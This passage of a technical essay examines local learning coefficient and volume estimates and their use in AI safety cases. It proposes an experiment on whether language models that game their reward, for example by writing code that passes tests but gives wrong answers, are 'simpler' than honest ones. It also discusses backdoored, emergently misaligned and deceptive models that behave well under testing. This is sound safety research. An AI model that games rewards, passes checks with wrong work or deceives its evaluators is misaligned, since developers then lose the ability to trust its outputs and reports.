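The hypothesis would have failed if the estimates had shown no consistent order, or the opposite one. The networks share an architecture and a dataset, and their training losses look the same. Their known differences are the settings and the test accuracy, and nobody identified different algorithms inside them. The experiment therefore tests whether the estimate is associated with generalisation, but provides little evidence about whether it can distinguish two mechanisms.

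Curvature might explain much of the pattern. Along a direction with curvature h, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step, so training cannot settle where h is above 2/η. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers this limit from 200 to 20. Noise from small batches also makes it harder to stay in steep regions. At a finite γ, lower curvature reduces the estimate without necessarily changing λ. The grokking paper also reports lower peak estimates at higher learning rates, and it calls its explanation interpretive.

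Training losses that look like zero on a plot can also differ by a large factor. Classifiers usually minimise the negative log probability of the right answer. When that probability is close to 1, both the loss and its curvature with respect to the network's output are approximately 1 minus the probability. A network with an average loss of 0.001 therefore has about ten times the curvature of one with a loss of 0.0001, measured with respect to the output. Plotting the training loss on a logarithmic scale, next to the trace of the Hessian, would show how much of the difference in the estimates these two quantities could predict.

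The true λ of a ResNet is unknown, so Lau and colleagues interpret only the differences between estimates for networks trained in almost the same way. This is sensible, but curvature and small differences in loss can also affect the differences between the estimates.

### Estimating the volume directly

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) test the idea that training tends to find solutions that fill more of parameter space. They estimate the volume around a checkpoint instead of the exponent that describes how fast that volume shrinks.

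Their neighbourhood contains settings of the weights whose predictions differ from the trained network's by less than a fixed amount, usually 0.01 nats on average. The comparison is with the network's own predictions rather than the right answers, so the checkpoint is always an exact minimum. They estimate the volume in three steps:

1. Choose a random direction from the checkpoint.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the predictions differ by the chosen amount.
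3. Repeat this for many directions and average r^n, where n is now the number of parameters. The volume is proportional to this average.

Moving the parameters in some directions has no effect on the predictions, which would make the volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight the volume by the normal distribution used to initialise the parameters. The result is the probability that a randomly initialised network would behave like the trained one. For Pythia-31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate this probability at one in 10^360,000,000.

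That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits that store a weight at standard precision. This may be partly because trained weights lie far out in the initial distribution, but the method also tends to underestimate the volume. In a long, thin region, almost every random direction soon reaches the edge, and the sample misses the few directions that contain most of the volume. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^100 is at most one in 10^100, so each estimate is a reliable lower bound, and a larger one is more accurate. Scherlis and Belrose raised the bound considerably by sampling flat directions more often. They found these directions using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps.

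Their main comparison uses an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, also trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one version normally and "poisoned" another by adding a term to the loss that rewards poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted its ordinary training data but generalised worse. Before reporting results, they predicted that among networks with low training loss, those that generalise better should have larger volumes. The fully trained poisoned network had the smaller volume, as predicted, whether volume was measured on held-out images or on the ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

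Earlier in training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. This lasted until about 30,000 steps, when the loss on held-out images and the loss on the poison set also diverged strongly from each other. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the reversal to the poisoning, which they say slowed learning at first and led to overfitting later. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the curve. The reversal doesn't contradict their prediction, which applied only to trained networks, but someone comparing volumes at an arbitrary checkpoint could have picked the wrong network as the better one.

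They had also predicted that volume would fall during training, and it did. But they allowed for exceptions when a network consolidates what it has learned, so a temporary increase would not have counted as a failure. The prediction about poisoned networks could have failed more easily, although an earlier volume method had already ranked small networks in the same order.

Comparing two lower bounds assumes that both fall short of the true volumes by similar amounts. The order was the same with and without the improved sampling, which gives the comparison some support. But without the improved sampling, one extreme direction determined almost the entire estimate for the normal network, and nobody knows how far either bound is from the true volume.

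### How volume and exponent can disagree

The LLC is the exponent λ in the volume law V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ, but the volume at a fixed tolerance ε also depends on the constant c. Suppose solution A has λ = 50 and c = 1, and solution B has λ = 60 and c = 10^30. At a tolerance of 0.01, B's volume is 10^10 times larger than A's. At a tolerance of 0.0001, it is 10^10 times smaller. Ranking the solutions by their volume at 0.01 would therefore make B the simpler one, even though A is simpler by λ.

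Neither answer is wrong. The Bayesian posterior after n examples depends roughly on the volume at a tolerance of 1/n, so c can matter as much as λ until n is large enough. For a finite training run, the volume at the right tolerance is therefore closer than λ to what determines which solution is preferred. But measuring the volume at one tolerance can't show how that preference changes with more data. Unlike λ, the volume also depends on the units of the weights, which Scherlis and Belrose set by using the initial distribution.

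They measured how their estimated volumes changed with the tolerance ε. For both image classifiers, the volume shrank roughly in proportion to ε^(n/2) between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats, as it would in a regular model with n parameters. If this scaling holds, the normal and poisoned networks have the same exponent and differ only in c. The LLC is that exponent, so even an exact LLC would not separate these two networks, although their volumes do.

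However, their method would probably give this exponent even for a degenerate network. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters and its loss depends quadratically on only ten of them. The true exponent is 5, so making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of 10^10. But almost every random direction includes some movement in those ten parameters, so the loss rises quadratically along it and the distance r shrinks by a factor of 10. The estimate depends on r^1000, so it shrinks by a factor of 10^1000, unless the distances are so large that the initial distribution limits the volume first. The measured exponent is therefore weak evidence about λ. Scherlis and Belrose suggest other reasons for the exponent. They say that differences in predictions may be less degenerate than the training loss, or that the initial distribution may cut off the flat directions.

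### Predictions made in advance and simpler measures

The experiments differ in how much they risked, and in whether a simpler measure gives the same answer.

| Alternatives | Result | Direction predicted in advance? | Simpler measure with the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and random tables | Lower estimate for addition | Yes, with growth rates | None reported |
| Before and after grokking | Estimate falls | Known from earlier work | Trace of the Hessian |
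| General and specialised regression | Estimate rises | Implied by theory, given the order of the solutions | Training loss |
| Stages in small transformers | Estimate helps define the stages | No independent test | Not applicable |
| Three policies in a grid world | Estimate rises twice | Yes | Regret |
| Optimiser settings for ResNet18 | Lower estimate with higher test accuracy | Yes, as a hypothesis | Possibly curvature |
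| Normal and poisoned classifiers | Larger volume for the normal one | Yes, after similar results on small networks | Loss on held-out images |

A change in the estimate during training is rarely a strict test of the theory. If the loss falls and λ rises, the lower loss can offset the higher λ. If both fall, the new solution is better in both respects, and training may have taken a long time to reach it. Only a rise in λ without a large enough fall in loss counts against the theory. Since loss usually falls during training, the theory can be made to fit almost any curve of estimates after the fact. Elliott and colleagues reduced this flexibility by predicting a rise at each transition, but the gradual fall within their third stage needed a separate explanation.

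The most useful comparisons are therefore between solutions with nearly equal training losses, as in grokking and the ResNet experiment. Loss on held-out data separates the solutions in both cases, but developers can't rely on it for a deceptive model that behaves well on every test they run. The main alternative is then curvature, which, like the estimate, they can measure on the training data. Ji and colleagues likewise found that simple measures based on the Fisher information did about as well as the estimate, or better, for the circuit components of Pythia-1B.

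An experiment that favoured λ over curvature would need two solutions that the estimate ranks correctly and the trace does not. The end of the grokking runs comes closest so far, since the estimate fell there while the trace rose. But accuracy on both the training and the held-out additions had stopped changing by then, so no independently known difference between the checkpoints could show which measure was right.

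## How a safety claim about simplicity could be tested

A model games its reward when it scores well on what its developers measure without doing what they wanted, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but gives wrong answers. Some simplicity arguments imply that training could favour such a model because gaming the reward is simpler than doing the task. This claim is easier to test than one about deceptive models, because researchers can already produce reward gaming on purpose and recognise it.

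Researchers have trained language models to game rewards, to misbehave when they see a hidden trigger (a backdoor), and to misbehave in general. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of the local learning coefficient (LLC, λ) of such a model with that of a benign counterpart.

The claim that "gaming is simpler" can't be tested as it stands, because the LLC depends on the architecture, the data and the loss. A testable version is that, for a specific network, set of tasks and training loss, solutions that game the reward have an LLC at least 50 lower than solutions that do the task. The threshold of 50 is arbitrary, but researchers have to choose it before they see any estimates.

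### Obtaining and labelling the two solutions

The test needs an environment with two scores, the one that training rewards and the one that developers care about. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an environment for language models. The proxy reward depends on whether a solution passes its tests, and the true reward on whether it is mathematically correct, so a model games the tests when its wrong solutions pass. In their experiments, models learned to do this from ordinary fine-tuning when as little as 1% of the demonstrations contained it, and the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. Researchers could therefore train the same model with and without such demonstrations, using many random seeds, and collect both kinds of checkpoint.

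Researchers should label each checkpoint by its behaviour alone, using cutoffs set in advance. A checkpoint might count as gaming if more than 90% of its passing solutions are wrong, and as intended if fewer than 1% are. Checkpoints in between need a separate category. A model that solves easy problems honestly and games the hard ones implements both strategies, so its λ cannot be used to tell which is simpler.

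Even a large collection of checkpoints may lack the gaming solution that people fear. All gaming solutions together hold at least as much posterior probability as any one of them, so finding one with a low free energy shows that gaming as a whole is at least that strongly preferred. Finding one with a high free energy shows much less, because training might reach another with a lower free energy that nobody has found. The same is true of intended solutions. A result therefore applies to the solutions found so far, and it is more convincing if the researchers searched equally hard for both kinds.

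### Matching the losses

Both groups of checkpoints need the same loss, data, inverse temperature β, localization strength γ, step size and chain length. This is possible even if the groups come from different training conditions, as long as those conditions don't change the solutions. In the experiment with the mouse and the cheese, Elliott and colleagues note that changing how often the cheese appears in the corner, or how strongly later rewards count, does not change the optimal or intermediate policies, provided neither setting is at an extreme. They can therefore compare agents from different training conditions using one fixed version of the regret.

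The training losses also have to match very closely. Suppose n is 10⁹ and the gaming solution's λ is lower by 100. Its advantage in free energy is 100 × log(10⁹), or about 2,072. The intended solution cancels this advantage if its loss is lower by 2,072/10⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶ nats per sample. If its loss is lower by more than that, the intended solution has the lower free energy despite its higher λ.

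| Samples n | Loss gap that cancels an LLC difference of 100 | Loss gap that cancels an LLC difference of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.016 |
| 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10¹² | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

A held-out sample can't reliably measure a gap of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the difference between the two models' losses on an example has a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over a billion fresh examples still has a standard error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. However, the posterior depends on the training loss, which researchers can compute exactly by running both models over the whole training set. The result holds only for that dataset, because another billion examples from the same source could easily shift the total loss difference by 3,000 in either direction, which is more than the advantage of 2,072.

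Incomplete training also biases the estimate, because the estimator multiplies any excess loss at the checkpoint by nβ. With n = 10⁹ and β = 1/log n, an excess of 2 × 10⁻⁶ makes the estimate too low by about 100. An excess too small to see on a loss curve can therefore create a false difference as large as the real one the researchers hope to find.

The sampler also has to be precise enough to detect the difference in λ. If both solutions have a true λ of about a million, a difference of 100 is 0.01%, whereas repeated estimates on small linear networks differed by 1 or 2%. A test on a full pretraining run would be realistic only if the difference were far larger. Fine-tuning is a better place to start because its datasets are small. With 10⁵ examples, the two solutions' losses have to match to about 0.01 nats, which is difficult but possible.

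Researchers can still compare solutions whose losses differ by reporting the gap and calculating the LLC difference that would offset it, which is n × gap/log n. If the estimated LLC difference is much smaller than that, the lower loss is enough to explain why one solution is preferred, without appealing to simplicity.

### A rule for refuting the claim

Different training runs give different estimates, so the comparison should count each run, not each sampling chain, as one data point. In the small transformers that learned modular addition, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 76 across runs. If 20 gaming runs and 20 intended runs varied this much, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the group averages would be about ±49. With five runs of each kind, it would be about ±111.

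The researchers could then commit to passing the claim if the whole interval lies below −50, failing it if the whole interval lies above −50, and calling the test inconclusive otherwise. With 20 runs of each kind, an average difference of −100 gives an interval from −149 to −51, so the claim passes. An average difference of zero gives an interval from −49 to 49, so it fails. With five runs of each kind, both of these averages would be inconclusive.

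Four further checks would make a pass more credible:

- The order should stay the same at several values of γ and nβ, since earlier examples showed that either can reverse it.
- The same settings should recover the known coefficients of linear networks.
- The researchers should report the trace of the Hessian for the same checkpoints. If curvature gives the same order, the result supports a claim about flatness as much as one about λ.
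- They should retrain the network many times on the original data and count how often each solution appears.

The last check matters most to a developer, because SGD may not choose as a Bayesian learner would.

### Choosing between two rules for brackets

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) carried out most of these steps on a toy task. They trained small transformers to classify bracket sequences as correctly or incorrectly formed. The training data leaves out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is badly nested, such as "))((". A network can therefore classify all the training data correctly with either of two rules. Nested accepts only properly nested sequences, and Equal-Count accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The omitted sequences can be used to test which rule a network has learned, because Nested rejects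 them and Equal-Count accepts them. On the original data, most networks learn Equal-Count.

Wang and Murfet wanted to change this proportion by changing the LLC of each solution. They used susceptibilities, which measure how an average over the sampled weights near a checkpoint would respond if one training example counted for more. Researchers can estimate a susceptibility without retraining by drawing weights with the usual sampler and calculating how the loss on that example varies together with the quantity being averaged. Wang and Murfet averaged the overall loss, so their susceptibilities measure how the LLC would change if a sequence counted for more.

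Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks and looked for sequences that affected the two solutions differently. "Almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, had high susceptibilities in Nested networks. "Almost equal" sequences, which have two brackets too many of one kind and an error early on, were selected for high susceptibilities in Equal-Count networks. Both rules reject both kinds of sequence, so adding more of either kind leaves both rules perfectly accurate. They predicted that each addition would raise the LLC of one solution and make that solution rarer. They estimated the LLC of 15 existing networks on each dataset, then trained 100 new networks per dataset.

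| Training data | Predicted change in the LLC | Estimated change in the LLC | Mean accuracy of new networks on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested sequences | Rise for Nested | Rise for Nested, little change for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost equal sequences | Rise for Equal-Count | Fall for both, larger for Nested | 0.497 |

A network with accuracy near 1 follows Nested, and one with accuracy near 0 follows Equal-Count. All 100 networks trained with extra almost nested sequences learned Equal-Count. The choice of data came from the theory, and the result is the best evidence so far that differences in λ can predict which of two solutions SGD will reach.

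One of the two LLC predictions failed, however. The almost equal sequences were supposed to make Equal-Count more complex, but they made Nested simpler instead. The difference between the two solutions still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a method based on small changes. The checkpoints may also no longer have been at a minimum of the new loss, which would lower the LLC estimates. Under a rule fixed in advance, this half of the experiment would have counted as a failed LLC prediction and a successful prediction about training.

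The results also have an explanation that does not involve λ. An almost nested sequence looks correct until its last two brackets, but its total is wrong, so a partly trained network that counts brackets easily classifies it correctly. An almost equal sequence has nearly the right total but breaks the nesting rule early, so it favours a network that tracks nesting. The added data may have made one rule more useful while the networks were still learning. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could look for sequences where this reasoning and the susceptibilities lead to different classifications.

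The argument also treats the two training losses as equal because both rules classify everything correctly, but two perfectly accurate networks can have different losses. With 100,000 examples, the gap between losses of 0.001 and 0.0001 would offset an LLC difference of about 8. Wang and Murfet note that the link between SGD and the posterior is still a hypothesis, and they count their result as further evidence for it.

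### Model organisms with extra training data

Ordinary training produces both bracket rules, but it may not produce a dangerous solution. If it doesn't, researchers have to build a model organism, a model they deliberately train to have an unwanted property so that they can study it. The extra data that produces the property also moves the weights away from any minimum of the original loss.

As a one-parameter example, suppose the original loss is u², minimized at u = 0, and the loss on the extra data is (u − 1)². If the extra data makes up 1% of the mixture, training settles at u = 0.01, where the original loss is 0.0001 above its minimum. With n = 10⁹ and β = 1/log n, this lowers the LLC estimate by about 4,800, although the parameter's true contribution is only 1/2. The error makes the model organism look simpler than it is, so an uncorrected test would be biased towards confirming that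 the bad solution is the simple one. At nβ = 30 the error is only 0.003, but the estimate then describes the landscape at a much coarser scale.

To fix this, researchers can remove the extra data and continue training on the original loss until it stops falling. If the model still games its reward, it may be a real solution to the original problem, and they can measure its LLC. If the gaming fades, the earlier model was probably never a stable solution to that problem, and its LLC under the original loss has no clear meaning. Khalifa and colleagues found that reward hacking resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which suggests that some model organisms would still game their reward after this further training.

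The intended solution is not a minimum of the mixed loss, so measuring both solutions on the mixture does not help. Extra data that both solutions handle equally well, like Wang and Murfet's bracket sequences, avoids this problem, but only if they agree on enough useful examples and researchers know both well enough to find those examples.

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that model organisms can also mislead in other ways. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data to misbehave on unrelated questions as well. A simplicity test could examine whether this general misalignment is easier to learn than misbehaviour confined to the training topic. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length.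 After the researchers equalised the lengths and kept the meaning, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. An LLC comparison based on the first dataset might have measured the complexity of writing long answers instead of the complexity of being misaligned.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that a more misaligned checkpoint and a less misaligned one are two points on the way to the same minimum, rather than two separate solutions. In most of its experiments, which included a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. Different learning schedules did not produce clearly separate minima with different behaviour. If the two checkpoints are heading to the same minimum, a difference in their local learning coefficient estimates would reflect how far training had gone. Training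 both further and checking that their labels still differ would guard against this.

### Preferences and rewards

The original free energy formula applies to a loss that is a negative log probability. Developers often train models on human preferences or rewards, and these cases need separate treatment.

A reward model scores each response, and developers use it to train other models. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen one over the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing response A over response B is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is A's score minus B's. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. As *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) points out, this loss is a proper negative log-likelihood, so the ordinary theory covers it if the pairs are independent.

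Matching losses is still awkward for reward models because two models can make identical choices but have different losses. Suppose one model scores every chosen response 5 points above the rejected one, and another scores it 6 points above. Their losses are about 0.0067 and 0.0025, and the gap of 0.0042 is about 2,000 times the loss gap that would cancel an LLC difference of 100 at n = 10⁹. If a model ranks every pair correctly, scaling up all its scores always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum at finite scores and the LLC is undefined. Contradictory labels or a penalty on large weights would restore a minimum, but the researchers would have to include any penalty in the loss they measure.

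In reinforcement learning, where regret replaces the loss, the theorem of Elliott and colleagues has an extra condition for policies that are only locally optimal: the regret estimates must not fluctuate too much near the policy. Researchers must verify this condition in a test of reward gaming, because at least one of the two solutions is likely to be suboptimal. Regret also has no natural unit. Doubling every reward doubles the regret but leaves λ unchanged, so the amount of data at which the preferred solution changes depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards.

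Even with a fixed scale, training may favor a gaming model that isn't simpler. Suppose that a gaming model passes all its tests and an honest one passes 95%, with a reward of 1 for each pass. After 100,000 episodes, the honest model would be preferred only if its LLC were lower by more than about 434, enough to offset the gap of 0.05 in average reward. If training produced gaming in this case, a developer would learn that the reward is flawed, but not whether gaming is simpler. A fair test would use only problems that the honest model can solve.

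### A reward model with nine billion parameters

The largest relevant experiment concerns a simple form of reward gaming. Reward models often prefer longer or more elaborately formatted responses, and models trained with them learn to exploit this preference. Elliott and colleagues suggest that reward models may have this preference because "longer is better" is simpler to represent than real quality. If so, the free energy formula predicts that training will favour the simpler rule whenever the two have comparable loss.

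Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an openly released language model, and then tried to remove this bias by reweighting the training pairs. They tested it on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs with an Easy split, where the better response is also longer or more formatted, and a Hard split, where the worse response is longer or more formatted. A model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard, so the difference between its two scores can be used as a behavioural label for reliance on style.

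Wang and colleagues estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the expected loss on every split. From these susceptibilities, they calculated how to weight the pairs to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, then retrained the model. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard, fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy, and hardly changed overall. A serious side effect was that accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy questions that a model should answer rather than refuse for safety reasons. They traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs involving refusals, and confirmed the link with a further experiment.

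The result shows that sampling near a checkpoint can provide useful information about a model of this size, but it does not show which model is simpler. Susceptibilities predict how behaviour responds to changes in the data, and such a prediction can succeed whether the biased model has the higher or lower λ.

The biased model may also have won because it was more accurate on its training data. Across open preference datasets, people or models chose the longer response 56 to 63% of the time. If the longer response is preferred 60% of the time, a model with no other information about the responses can use length to lower its loss by about 0.020 nats per pair. Over 74,508 pairs, that reduction would offset an LLC difference of about 134. A model that also uses content would probably gain less from length, but such a gain could explain the bias without simplicity playing a role.

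The two groups of models would still suit a direct test. They share an architecture and a source of data, and a public benchmark supplies the labels. The debiased models are organisms in the sense above, since they were trained on reweighted data in which about 5% of the pairs had their preferences reversed. Researchers would have to train them further on the original pairs and check whether the bias returned before comparing the LLC estimates. With about 75,000 pairs, a loss gap of 0.015 would cancel an LLC difference of 100, and ordinary measurements could detect a gap of that size.

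### From small models to large ones

A developer would want to apply the result to a model much larger than the ones tested. The theory doesn't guarantee that the solution with the lower λ would still have the lower λ in a larger network, because λ depends on the architecture. Experiments on modular addition gave conflicting results about whether the estimate of λ grows with a network's width.

Wang and colleagues found that the data weights they calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. The weights worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. This suggests that the same training pairs encourage the same shortcut across a family of models, but it doesn't show whether the shortcut keeps its place in the order of λ. Researchers could test that by measuring λ for both solutions at several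 model sizes, predicting the difference at the next size, and counting a reversed order as a failure. If several such predictions held, they would support cautious extrapolation within that family.

### What a result would be worth in a safety case

The strongest advocates of this kind of evidence work at or with Timaeus, the organisation behind much of the LLC software. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers shape a model's values almost entirely through its training data, without understanding how the data determines what the model learns. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) says that interpretability should at least be able to distinguish a deceptive model from an aligned one that behaves identically in training. He presents Bayesian learning as an idealised model of SGD whose predictions researchers check on real networks, and accepts that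 this leaves a gap. An LLC comparison is attractive for a safety case because it concerns the stage at which training selects between solutions, whereas behavioural tests come later.

Sceptics can accept all this and still give the measurement little weight. Some of the critics Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond to would rather put the effort into deployment safeguards and policy. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether current methods suit the failures that behavioural tests miss. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on these methods, and cite recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. The LLC is particularly weak here because drawing a conclusion about a deployed model from an estimate requires four assumptions, each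 supported by partial evidence at best: that the estimate reflects λ, that λ dominates the free energy at the actual amount of data, that SGD follows the posterior, and that the tested solutions resemble the ones that matter.

Suppose the test finds gaming simpler in 80% of the cases where training would produce gaming, and in 40% of the cases where it would not. A positive result then doubles the odds that training would produce gaming. Someone who started at a probability of 25%, Carlsmith's estimate for scheming, would move to 40%, and someone who started at 0.1%, as Belrose and Pope did, would move to 0.2%. The two would still disagree about as much as before. Nobody has measured the real error rates, which would require running the test on many pairs of solutions and counting how often training reaches each.

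If gaming turned out to have the lower λ at matched losses, a developer would have good reason to expect gaming from that architecture, data and loss, especially if repeated training runs also produced it more often. This result would justify changing the data or the reward, and looking harder for gaming in the finished model. It would not show that any particular model games its reward, which a direct test of behaviour can establish with less work.

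The opposite result would remove one reason to expect gaming. Within the scope of the experiment, a developer could cite it against a critic who relied on simplicity alone. Citing it as evidence that a model is honest would be a mistake, because gaming might still have a lower loss, be easier to reach from the starting weights, or have a simpler form that the researchers did not find. A safety case should also hold this result to a higher standard of evidence than the first, because a mistake here would lead people to trust a dangerous model.

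The meaning of a null result depends on the width of the confidence interval. If the interval runs from −20 to 20 and the sampler has passed its checks, the effect of simplicity is probably too weak to matter much in that setting. With 100,000 examples, a λ difference of 20 is equivalent to a loss gap of only 0.0023, so the developer should look at accuracy and the path of training instead. If the interval runs from −500 to 500, the developer has learned nothing about the claim and should treat it as untested in the safety case.
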